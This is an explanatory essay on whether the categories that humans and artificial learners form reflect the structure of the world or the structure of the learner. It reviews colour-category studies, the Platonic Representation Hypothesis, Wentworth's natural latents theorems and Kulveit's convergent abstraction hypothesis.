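# Varying artificial learners' sensors, objectives and architectures to separate the structure of the world from the structure of the learner

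## The question and the experimental method

People sort things into categories, such as liquids and solids or red things and green things. Philosophers have long disputed whether such categories follow divisions that exist in the world anyway or whether people impose them for their own purposes. A recent approach is to train artificial learners and see which categories they form. A *learner* is any system, animal or artificial, that changes its internal states in response to data. The artificial ones are nearly always neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that training changes step by step to improve performance at some task. If very different learners form the same category, it may be a *natural abstraction*, a summary of part of the world that a wide range of learners would use because of how the world is structured. If only people form it, it may be a *human-specific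 category*, which exists because of human senses, needs, brains or culture.

### Why agreement among people settles little

The traditional evidence comes from comparing cultures, and much of it points to agreement. *Matching based on biological categories in Orangutans (Pongo abelii) and a Gorilla* summarises a meta-analysis which found that folk and scientific concepts largely coincide across cultures, with local beliefs mattering more at abstract levels. For colour, Berlin and Kay argued that all languages draw on the same eleven basic categories. But Zuni has no term for orange, and Berinmo has a single category for most of what English speakers call green and blue, as *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* recounts.

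Even if every apparent exception to agreement between cultures could be explained away, the agreement could still come from either the structure of the world or the biology people share. Speakers of Hausa and Catalan have the same three kinds of colour receptor, similar bodies and the same kind of brain. Their agreement about red may come from the light or from their receptors, and studying more languages does not remove this shared-biology confound, because the speakers all have the same receptors. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence therefore treat similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general, and suggest that psychology may be better at finding categories that are not universal. Disagreement between cultures is stronger evidence because, as *The natural abstraction hypothesis: implications and evidence* points out, human minds are very similar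 compared with the full range of possible minds. If even people from different cultures categorise a domain differently, we should not expect less similar minds to agree on it.

Two studies of colour show how hard the confound is to remove. The simulations in *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* kept the social process of naming the same but replaced human limits on colour perception with random ones. Different naming systems emerged, so perception affects naming. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, tested macaques, whose colour vision is almost identical to ours. In 209,456 trials, four animals saw a coloured cue and then had to pick the matching colour from four options. An animal with a colour category should make errors biased towards the category's centre. The standard analysis did suggest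 two shared categories, a peach and a teal, but a more sensitive model explained the pattern by unevenness in the colour scale from which the stimuli were drawn. One monkey had a category of its own, but the group shared none, whereas people in comparable tasks show four.

So human-like eyes are not enough to produce shared colour categories. Garside and colleagues infer that something like language is also necessary. They may be right, but macaques differ from people in many other ways, and researchers cannot breed macaques that differ from people only in language.

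### What an experimenter can change

Something close to that experiment is possible with a network. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) chose a network because they could control all of its visual input and train it on a single task, which they could not do with any living species. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022) describe networks more generally as a language for expressing falsifiable theories about the brain. An experimenter can change any one of four factors while keeping the other three fixed.

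- The *sensor*, or modality, is the channel through which a learner receives data: one network may take in photographs of dogs and another written descriptions of them.
- The *objective* is the quantity that training makes a network increase or decrease, for instance the number of photographs it labels wrongly.
- The *architecture* is the fixed wiring plan, set before any training: a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, while a transformer lets distant patches of the image influence one another directly.
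- The *training data* are the examples themselves: *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* describes models of one design that researchers trained afresh on different image sets, some made up of objects and others of scenes.

Labels are a problem for this purpose because a network that learns from the label "dog" has been given a human category. *Self-supervised learning* avoids this problem by training on unlabelled data, for example by hiding part of a photograph and having the network predict the missing part.

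Data alone never determine how a learner will generalise to a new case. An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. For example, a learner trained on photographs of elephants could identify them by their shape or by the texture of their skin. Most classically trained vision networks tend to rely on texture, while people tend to rely on shape. Architecture is one source of such bias. In *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of architecture from scratch on biological images and found that architecture affected the scale of the features learned.

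Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) report a large experiment of this kind on vision in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 existing networks, broke each network's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks. To isolate architecture, they used 64 networks of four designs that had all learned to classify the same collection of photographs. To isolate the objective, they used 25 networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained on a different visual task. Seven more had the same architecture and objective but different training data. They acknowledge that the control is only approximate. The experiment also doesn't vary the sensor, because all 162 networks take in images.

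A network that forms a category without some ingredient shows that the ingredient is not necessary for the category, but not that people do without it. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) stress the difference between necessary and sufficient mechanisms, using a case study of visual reasoning in which feedback connections may not be necessary.

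### Comparing what two learners have learned

A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. A common vision network, for example, turns a photograph of a mug into 2,048 numbers. *Convergence* is the finding that separately trained learners come to have similar representations or categories. We can compare two networks by checking which items have representations that lie close together in each. We cannot compare the lists number by number, because they may differ in length and the seventh number in one network may be unrelated to the seventh in another.

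The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* does this. Both networks receive the same items, or matched ones, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each item, the experimenter finds the *k* items nearest to it in network A's representation and the *k* nearest in network B's, counts the items that appear on both lists, and divides by *k*. The average over all *n* items is the score:

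score = (1/*n*) × Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

where N_A(*i*) is the set of item *i*'s nearest neighbours in A, and N_B(*i*) the set in B.

With *k* = 10, the mug has ten closest pictures in network A, and its caption has ten closest captions in network B. A cup, a jug and a teapot appear on both lists, and the other seven entries on each do not match. The mug's score is therefore 3/10, or 0.3, and the two networks would score 0.3 overall if every item had that score.

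Whether a score of 0.3 is high depends partly on the *null baseline*, the score that two unrelated representations would get by chance. With 1,001 items, each item has 1,000 possible neighbours. If the lists were random, each entry on A's list would have a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on B's, and the expected score would be 0.01. A score of 0.3 is thirty times that, but most of an item's listed neighbours still differ between the two networks.

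### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is an at least partly testable version of the idea that the world supplies the categories. It has three sub-claims.

Abstractability is a claim about the world alone, that a few variables are enough to summarise everything about a system that matters far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, yet to predict the rest of the machine one mostly needs to know how the gear is turning. Erik and colleagues explain that the speed of rotation survives in the summary because one can work it out from any small patch of the gear, whereas distant patches carry no usable information about the motion of a single atom.

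Human-compatibility is the further claim that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the sub-claim that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence each require a different experiment. One can test abstractability without a learner by simulating a physical system and computing how many variables in one region help to predict another region far away. Testing human-compatibility requires a comparison with people. Mahner and colleagues made one using a data set in which participants saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The half of each network's dimensions that recurred most across networks predicted 42% of the choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing, a small but real difference. Testing convergence requires many dissimilar learners,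 and comparing networks only with other networks tests convergence but not the other two properties.

The sub-claims are distinct, and convergence alone does not prove that the category lies in the world. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable networks converge because they all come to model the same reality, makes roughly that inference. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, objects that learners under similar pressures might also converge for reasons that lie in the learners. Current networks are also less varied than they look. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) points out that they mostly learn from photographs that people took, often with labels that people chose, through architectures that borrow from human vision. To that extent, the training set reintroduces the shared-biology confound.

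### Two arms of the method

One kind of experiment puts different learners in the same world. For example, Mahner and colleagues tested 162 networks on one set of photographs. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) extends this approach to animals, comparing newborn chicks with machines raised in the same surroundings. The other kind keeps the learner the same and changes its world.

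A small experiment on mice is the clearest example of altering the world instead of the learner. Mice that had learned to tell natural scenes apart relied on some orientations in the pictures more than on others. This preference might have been built into their visual system, or they might have learned it from the pictures. To find out which, *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes* trained four new mice on the same pictures rotated by 90°. A built-in preference would have stayed at the same orientations, but the preference shifted by about 90°, which suggests that the mice had learned it from the pictures.

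Experimenters can do the same far more freely with artificial learners. In *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, a simulated pair of eyes that received normal input developed more units responding to vertical and horizontal edges than to other orientations. With altered input, the distribution was different. Linguists also train language models on text in which they have removed or changed particular constructions, to find out which cues a model needs to generalise. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) notes that this is called controlled rearing, a term that originally meant raising an animal from birth in an environment where the experimenter controls everything it sees.

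If a category changes when the data change, it was not already built into the learner. It may still not be natural, because it could reflect quirks of the data, such as the habits of photographers. Ruling out those quirks requires data from another source, and finding out whether the category depends on one kind of learner requires training different learners on the same data.

### A toy case

In a hypothetical world of eight objects, each object is round or square, hot or cold, and loud or silent, and every combination occurs once. Learner A senses shape and heat, while learner B senses heat and sound.

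A can sort the objects into at most four groups, such as the round hot ones, and each group holds one loud and one silent object that A cannot tell apart. B can also form four groups, each holding a round object and a square one that B cannot tell apart. A division that both can draw must keep together every pair that either of them confuses. The only such division separates the hot objects from the cold ones, so heat is the only property on which A and B can agree.

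Agreement between learners cannot be the only mark of reality, because that test would exclude shape and sound, even though the round objects still roll and the loud ones still make a noise. B has no data on shape, so it does not contradict A about it. Real animals are in the same position. Flowers have ultraviolet patterns that bees respond to but human eyes cannot detect. Erik and colleagues allow for this in their version of the hypothesis, which requires only that learners use subsets of the same abstractions, so one learner may track a gear's speed and another its temperature.

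Two learners, A and B, would contradict each other if both sensed heat but A drew the line between hot and cold at 40 degrees and B drew it at 70. The line would then look like a product of the learners, even though heat itself would not. The hypothesis has to rule out too much contradiction of this kind. Otherwise every learner could track its own blend of a gear's speed and temperature, and there would be no definite set of abstractions to converge on.

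If we change the world so that every round object is loud and every square one is silent, A's division by shape and B's division by sound pick out the same objects. Comparing their groupings would then show agreement, although neither learner has the other's sensor. This agreement is more interesting than their agreement on heat because a shared sensor cannot explain it. Bosch and colleagues give a real parallel in which echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers provide very different information but can all indicate a solid object in the way.

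The categories a learner forms can depend on its objective as well as its sensors. With the original eight objects, suppose training rewards A for predicting which objects will roll down a slope, and B for predicting which will wake a sleeper. Heat doesn't help with either task, so a learner with limited capacity may well stop representing it. If both do, A and B no longer share any category, even though both can still sense heat.

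De Vries and colleagues took a network trained to name objects in photographs, froze it, and trained only a new output layer to sort coloured words into a handful of narrow bands of hue. Then they shifted the bands around the colour circle and repeated the procedure. Most of the borders between colours stayed roughly in place, which suggests that the frozen network already had about seven colour categories. The borders largely matched those of human observers. This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that macaques, which also lack language, showed no shared categories. One possible explanation is that people chose the network's thousand object labels, so human language shaped its task. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, a few stable borders remained, but the human-like division of hues did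 not appear.

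## The view that agreement comes from the world

The simplest explanation for agreement between different learners is that they are all learning about the same world. If a network trained on photographs and a network trained on text both group dogs with wolves, perhaps dogs really resemble wolves, and both photographs and text reflect that resemblance. The best-known version of this view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, rests mostly on measurements of existing networks. John Wentworth's theory of natural latents consists of theorems about when two models of the world must have a variable in common.

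### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks with different objectives, architectures, data and sensors are converging on one representation, a statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the modern version, a photograph and a caption are two shadows of the real world. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

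The case gets stronger as the learners' data get less alike. If networks trained on the same photographs agree more as they improve, they may only be getting better at picking up quirks of that collection. Agreement is harder to explain this way when the networks were trained on different collections, and harder still when one was trained only on pictures and the other only on text.

### The original experiments

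Huh and colleagues first compared 78 existing vision networks. Seventeen were transformers, from tiny to giant, with various training objectives. Sixty were convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs or synthetic images, and one was an untrained convolutional network with random weights. They tested every network on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and *k* = 10.

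The networks that solved the most tasks agreed most with one another, and the weak ones varied more, as the hypothesis predicts. But competence and training data probably vary together in this sample. A network trained only on synthetic images is likely to do worse on photographs, and it has also learned from images of a different world.

The comparison across sensors used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision networks received the pictures, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families received the captions. Quanta Magazine reports that there were five vision models and eleven language models. The better a language model was at predicting ordinary web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP-type networks, which learn from pictures and captions together, matched the language models best,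 as one would expect, and the match weakened after further training on classification labels.

The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Two random lists would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or real disagreement. They also compared many pairs of layers and kept the best pair, which favours high scores. Neighbour overlap still grows with model size after the corrections in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

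The choice of score affects what the result means. They first tried a common measure that compares all the similarities in two representations, including those between unrelated items, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to comparing nearest neighbours, arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is a reasonable choice for studying categories, which group similar things together. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the hypothesis in its strict form requires agreement on all distances, and overlap between neighbours is a much weaker kind of agreement.

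Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while most of what we encounter in the world has features that are hard to translate into another medium. He pointed out that people still visit art museums although they could stay at home with the catalogue. A later, larger test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), partly supports him, since pictures and text agreed well on an object's class but less well on the fine ordering within a class.

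Huh and colleagues also draw on experiments that join networks together. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi cut two vision networks in half and connected the first half of one to the second half of the other through a simple learned mapping. A network trained on objects and a network trained on scenes still worked well when joined, and their early layers were more interchangeable than their later ones. Merullo and colleagues joined a vision network to a language model through a single linear mapping, and the combination could answer questions about pictures. These experiments test whether one network can use another's representations, so the results don't depend on the choice of similarity score. However, the mapping has to be trained, and it may account for some of the success.

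### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues name three pressures towards a shared representation. The first comes from having many tasks. A network that only has to tell bananas from fire engines can use colour, shape or the presence of wheels. If it must also judge ripeness, count the wheels and find the banana in a fruit bowl, fewer representations will work. They argue that large data sets have the same effect, and that predicting text already combines many tasks.

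Network size is another pressure toward agreement. If an objective has one best representation, a small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. Larger networks can come closer to the best representation and so to each other.

A large network can also fit the same data in many more ways than a small one, some of them needlessly complicated. The paper's answer is that deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and that larger ones do so more strongly.

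These pressures would explain why networks come to resemble one another, but they depend on the world to different degrees. The argument from many tasks ties the representation to reality only to the extent that the tasks do. The argument from size assumes that a single best representation exists. The preference for simplicity is an inductive bias of the learner, and it leads toward the truth only if the world is simple in the same sense. Huh and colleagues suggest that it is, citing the simplicity of the fundamental laws of physics, but it is not obvious that everyday objects are simple too.

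### The derivation from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about what the networks might be converging to. They offer it as one candidate among several.

In their idealised world, history is a sequence of separate events. Sensors turn each event *z* into observations, such as a picture *x* from a camera or a sentence *y* from a writer. The learner is *contrastive*, which means that it receives observations in pairs and has to tell positive pairs, which come from nearby moments, from negative pairs, which come from moments each picked at random. It converts each observation into a representation *f*(*x*) and scores each pair by the *inner product* of the two representations, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

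The best possible verdict is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive. By Bayes' rule, those odds depend on how often the two observations occur near each other compared with how often they would do so by chance. A perfectly trained learner therefore satisfies

⟨*f*(*x*ₐ), *f*(*x*ᵦ)⟩ = log [ *P*near(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ) / (*P*(*x*ₐ) *P*(*x*ᵦ)) ] + *c*

where *P*near is the probability of drawing the two observations as a nearby pair, and *c* is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations.

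Suppose a boiling kettle, a steamed-up window and a snowman each make up a tenth of all events. Two moments picked at random would show the kettle and then the window 1% of the time, and the kettle and then the snowman just as often. If nearby moments show the kettle and then the window 5% of the time, the pointwise mutual information of that pair is log 5, or about 1.6. If they show the kettle and then the snowman 0.1% of the time, it is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The learner should therefore give the kettle a representation similar to the window's and different from the snowman's.

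Suppose every event produces exactly one picture, and no two events produce the same picture. Then the probability of a picture is the probability of the event behind it, and the pointwise mutual information of two pictures equals that of the two events. If the same holds for sentences, a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only sentences will arrive at the same inner products, up to a constant.

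This step depends on the assumption that the sensors lose no information. The toy world of eight objects does not satisfy it, because learner A cannot sense sound and so receives only four different observations for the eight objects. The statistics of its observations therefore differ from those of the world and need not match learner B's. If the assumption does hold, pictures and sentences contain exactly the same information about events, so it is much less surprising that learners can reach the same representation from either.

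The derivation also requires both sensors to record the same events with the same frequencies, which is unlikely if people tend to photograph weddings but write about elections. The learner must have unlimited data and solve its training problem perfectly. In addition, inner products cannot reproduce every possible table of pointwise mutual information. The paper proves that they can in one case, where no two different events occur together more often than chance and all such pairs are associated to nearly the same degree. The kettle and the window do not meet these conditions. Huh and colleagues call the restriction somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed, since networks can converge without representing the table exactly.

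Later work has widened the class of learners. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states a "Platonic Representation Theorem" for networks that learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of a related one. The theorem allows a range of objectives and lets each sensor pair states of the world in its own way. But like earlier work, it relies on the central idealisation that different states always produce different observations.

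Huh and colleagues tested the co-occurrence idea on colour. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours from small photographs, computed how much more often than chance two colours appeared within four pixels of each other, and laid the colours out in space so that those that often appeared together were close. They also laid out 20 colour words, using the distances between the words' representations in two language networks. The layouts roughly matched each other and a standard colour space in which equal distances are meant to correspond to equal differences in how people see colour.

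This is good evidence that text and images contain some of the same information about which colours are similar. It doesn't settle where colour categories come from, because a smooth layout has no borders. A learner could place orange between red and yellow without dividing them into categories. The images also come from cameras that record light in three channels chosen to suit human eyes.

### What its authors concede

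Huh and colleagues make their most important concession about sensors that lose information. They ask how language could convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Touch can reveal the shape of a ball but not its colour. For such cases, they suggest a weaker hypothesis that two representations align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each network.

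In a preliminary test of this idea, they had a language model shorten very detailed descriptions of pictures to various lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation matched that of the picture. So part of the gap between 0.16 and 1 may be due to captions that leave most of the picture out, though the test does not show how much.

They also expect narrow systems to be exceptions. A network that predicts the structure of proteins and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either might do better with a shortcut than with a faithful model of the world. They had not yet seen the same degree of convergence in robotics. Finally, they admit that researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do, on hardware that favours certain designs, and that this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.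 This is a rival explanation of the main result.

### Shared structure without Platonism

Even researchers who accept the measurements disagree about what they mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the modest claim that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations from the metaphysical claim that they all reveal a single underlying reality.

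Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, defend the claim that structure is shared but reject the Platonic account of it. Some of their evidence comes from experiments that match images to words without any paired examples. In one experiment they review, Schnaus and colleagues matched ten image categories to ten words using only the pattern of similarities within each set, with up to 100% accuracy. A classifier based on the same idea labelled 51.1% of a standard set of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Such matching requires a good deal of common structure.

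According to Ramidi and Scharp, Huh and colleagues conflate several claims: that networks share a structure, that the shared part is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that its accuracy is growing, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The later claims need separate evidence. Ramidi and Scharp argue for the first claim and against the last, and take no position on the others.

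Their best counterexample is dragons. The English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in a representation of English, the Portuguese word has the equivalent neighbours in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Different learners would therefore agree about dragons even though dragons don't exist. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that books and paintings of dragons are part of the world too. That seems right, but the defender would then be conceding the point at issue here, because a category that exists only in human stories is a very clear case of a human-specific category.

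They also use an experiment of John Locke's. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Words for how warm something feels may therefore describe our own reactions more than the water. Words that seem simple could also turn out to be complicated. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Ramidi and Scharp's version applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. If we had started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", we would need a date to define "green". Our own vocabulary might look as contrived as "grue" if it were translated into whatever terms are fundamental.

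These arguments count against the claim that shared categories are fundamental. They are weaker against the modest reading, and Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may have no physical meaning beyond being a label that links observations. A category can also be natural in the sense used here without being fundamental. For example, no single molecule has a temperature, but a wide range of learners might find temperature the right summary of a gas.

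Ramidi and Scharp argue that words, pixels and sounds show similar patterns because people made them, and that the patterns come from how people experience the world. On this account, the world is still a cause of the agreement, but it shapes the data through human experience. They propose training networks on several kinds of data from one simulated world, where the experimenter knows the true structure and can check whether the networks recover it.

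### Natural latents

Wentworth's approach starts from latent variables rather than networks. A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations but that is not itself directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. Two people could make identical predictions about a coin, a gas or an economy while using completely different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one person's latent variable is guaranteed to be available in the other person's model.

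Take two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once one knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: one can work out Λ from either part alone, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Their standard example is a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two well-separated regions. Temperature satisfies redundancy because measuring either region gives very nearly the same value. It also satisfies mediation, because collisions between molecules scramble all the other details, so once we know the temperature, the exact state of one region doesn't help us guess the exact state of the other. Temperature is therefore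 a good approximation to a natural latent of the gas.

The main theorem assumes that two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, divide the world into those two parts in the same way, and each have a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen, if and only if hers is natural.

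The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. If Alice's latent can be read off either part, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's latent must contain it. For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use that satisfies mediation. Bob could use a complete copy of *X*₁, which satisfies mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁. He could equally have copied *X*₂, so it must also be a function of *X*₂, and that is the redundancy condition. If both Alice and Bob have natural latents, each is a function of the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling.

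The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most flips in each batch were heads. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, because only the bias links the two batches. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches will have the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the uncertainty about one batch's majority after seeing the other batch is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Any other variable that fully explained the link between the batches would have to determine the majority equally well.

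The exact bias is harder to handle because each batch of 1,000 flips determines it only to within about three percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser "stochastic" condition, which requires only that one part reveal about as much about the latent as all the parts together. The online version of *Natural Latents* explains that this condition gave much less satisfying guarantees. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they announced that whenever a loose latent exists, a strict one does too, but their proof had a fatal flaw. Lorell posted a new, computer-checked proof in August 2026. It allows the strict latent's errors to be up to 1,771 times as large as the loose one's, and others have since reduced that factor to below 100.

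Natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two coins land the same way up 80% of the time, and every combination of heads and tails is possible. The coins are related, but no fact about them can be learned with certainty from each coin separately, except trivial facts that are true in every case. They have no exact natural latent, and two reasoners could explain the relation between them with different variables. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature always has the same value in both parts and accounts for the whole relation between them. The theory therefore implies that the world supplies some of our categories and leaves others open, which is more informative than a blanket claim that the world supplies them.

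### From the theorems to real learners

The theorems are about what Bob's latent contains and leave open how his model is organised. If his latent is a complete copy of the left half of the gas, he has all the information needed to compute the temperature, but he may never compute it. Two of his representations would be close together when the molecules were in similar positions, so his nearest neighbours could be quite unlike Alice's. Two networks can therefore have a low mutual nearest-neighbour score without contradicting the theorems.

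Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real learners will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the relation between the parts. A learner that has to predict one part from another through a bottleneck, which limits how much information it can pass along, should tend to keep that variable and drop the rest. A natural latent is also the largest variable recoverable from every part, so it should suit a learner that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs. They say only that we should "intuitively expect" this. The argument is plausible, and experimenters could test it by varying the bottleneck, since a learner with a tighter one should be more likely to represent the natural latent.

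As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they mention that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain structure people can interpret, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks. They also cite Huh and colleagues. Because the theory relies on the same measurements to connect it with actual networks, the two programmes are not independent support for each other.

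The theorem also doesn't apply directly to those measurements. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same two things, whereas a vision network and a language model have no observations in common. One could still let *X*₁ be a photograph and *X*₂ its caption. Either one is usually enough to tell that there is a dog in the scene, so the dog's presence comes close to satisfying redundancy. A network given only the photograph or only the caption therefore has enough information to represent the dog. But neither network is trained to explain how photographs and captions are related, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will represent the dog.

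## The view that agreement comes from similar learners

Sharks descend from fish and dolphins from land mammals, yet they have nearly the same shape. Biologists call the development of similar features in organisms with different origins *convergent evolution*. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, thinks the agreement between neural networks is a similar phenomenon. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026), he hypothesized that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments.

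Kulveit accepts that learners converge, but treats this as a fact about how they learn. His claim is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, so most of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis fits it equally well. The two views differ on what would happen if the learners changed. A category that lies in the world should survive large changes if the learner still receives the relevant information, whereas a merely convergent one could appear in every network trained so far and still disappear under a new architecture or objective. Kulveit regards natural latents as one important source of convergence, but thinks they don't determine which abstractions a particular learner will use.

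### Shared pressures and shared environments

Kulveit thinks the most widespread pressure on learners is the need to compress information. Computation uses energy, so every learner has a reason to prefer short descriptions. An exact physical description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and momentum are often enough. Arithmetic saves effort in the same way, because a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it separately for apples and sheep. Kulveit therefore expects animals, vision networks and even video-compression programs to represent bodies in space.

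Which further abstractions two learners share should depend on how much of their environment they share. Kulveit distinguishes four levels:

- *Physics*: everything in the universe encounters objects that persist, causes and effects, and the same dimensions of space and time. Aliens should therefore discover arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects and causal structure.
- *Scale*: human models of the world centre on about a metre, a second and a kilogram. Aliens that live at similar scales and act in similar surroundings should also have categories like solid objects, liquids, containers, tools and obstacles. Kulveit adds markets to this list.
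- *Sensors*: learners that rely on vision will form different abstractions from those that rely on sonar or smell.
- *Human-made data*: aliens who studied Earth or learned from human records should also share apples, chairs, money, smiles and promises.

Kulveit remarks that machines are the aliens that have actually arrived, and that a fairly general network trained on raw photographs learns about apples. But people took those photographs, and in his own scheme apples belong to the level of human-made data. The network's success therefore doesn't show that a learner without such data would have the category.

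### Contingency

A convergent feature usually depends on an earlier feature that might never have evolved. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all have a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved a different body shape. Biologists call this dependence on history *contingency*.

*Contingency*, an essay from Kulveit's research group, recommends asking what a feature is contingent on instead of whether it is contingent. Trees evolved many times, but only among plants with special tissue for carrying water and nutrients, and that tissue evolved once, more than 400 million years ago. The answer also depends on the definition of a tree. Trees are contingent on the narrower group of seed plants if they must have rings in their trunks, but only on land plants if any tall organism that lives on sunlight counts. Similarly, the more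 strictly we define an artificial learner's category, the more likely it should be to depend on the details of the learner.

The squid example is not clear-cut, because the water has shaped squid too. *Review of Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis in Biomimetic Applications for Underwater Vehicles* points out that they also have streamlined bodies. But they swim differently from fish. *The hydrodynamics of jet propulsion swimming* cites estimates that a squid moving by jet propulsion may spend 3.5 to 5 times as much energy on travel as a fish that swims by bending its body. The shared environment led squid and fish to a similar body shape, but it didn't lead squid to the way of swimming that uses less energy.

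Biologists dispute how much living in water explains the resemblance even between sharks and dolphins. In *Body-axis organization in tetrapods*, Figueirido, Serrano and colleagues (2022) describe an "externalist" view, on which natural selection repeatedly produces the best solution to the same problem, and an "internalist" view, on which the same forms recur because embryos can develop in only a limited number of ways. To find out how much each contributes, they propose charting the possible body plans of four-limbed animals and their descendants, including plans that never evolved, and simulating how well each would swim. If the forms that recur are also the best swimmers, selection is the likelier explanation. If equally good forms never evolved, development may have ruled them out.

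A similar test should be easier with networks. Researchers could construct by hand a representation very different from the ones networks usually learn, and measure how well a network performs with it. If the network performed just as well but ordinary training never produced that representation, we would have reason to attribute the usual agreement to the training.

### Wings and the physics of flight

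One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* replied to Kulveit that convergent wings and the physics of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon, because wings wouldn't converge without the physics. Another wanted a clearer account of how features of the world differ from abstractions that similar learners share. This commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use limited time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If so, learners with different sensors should still share many abstractions.

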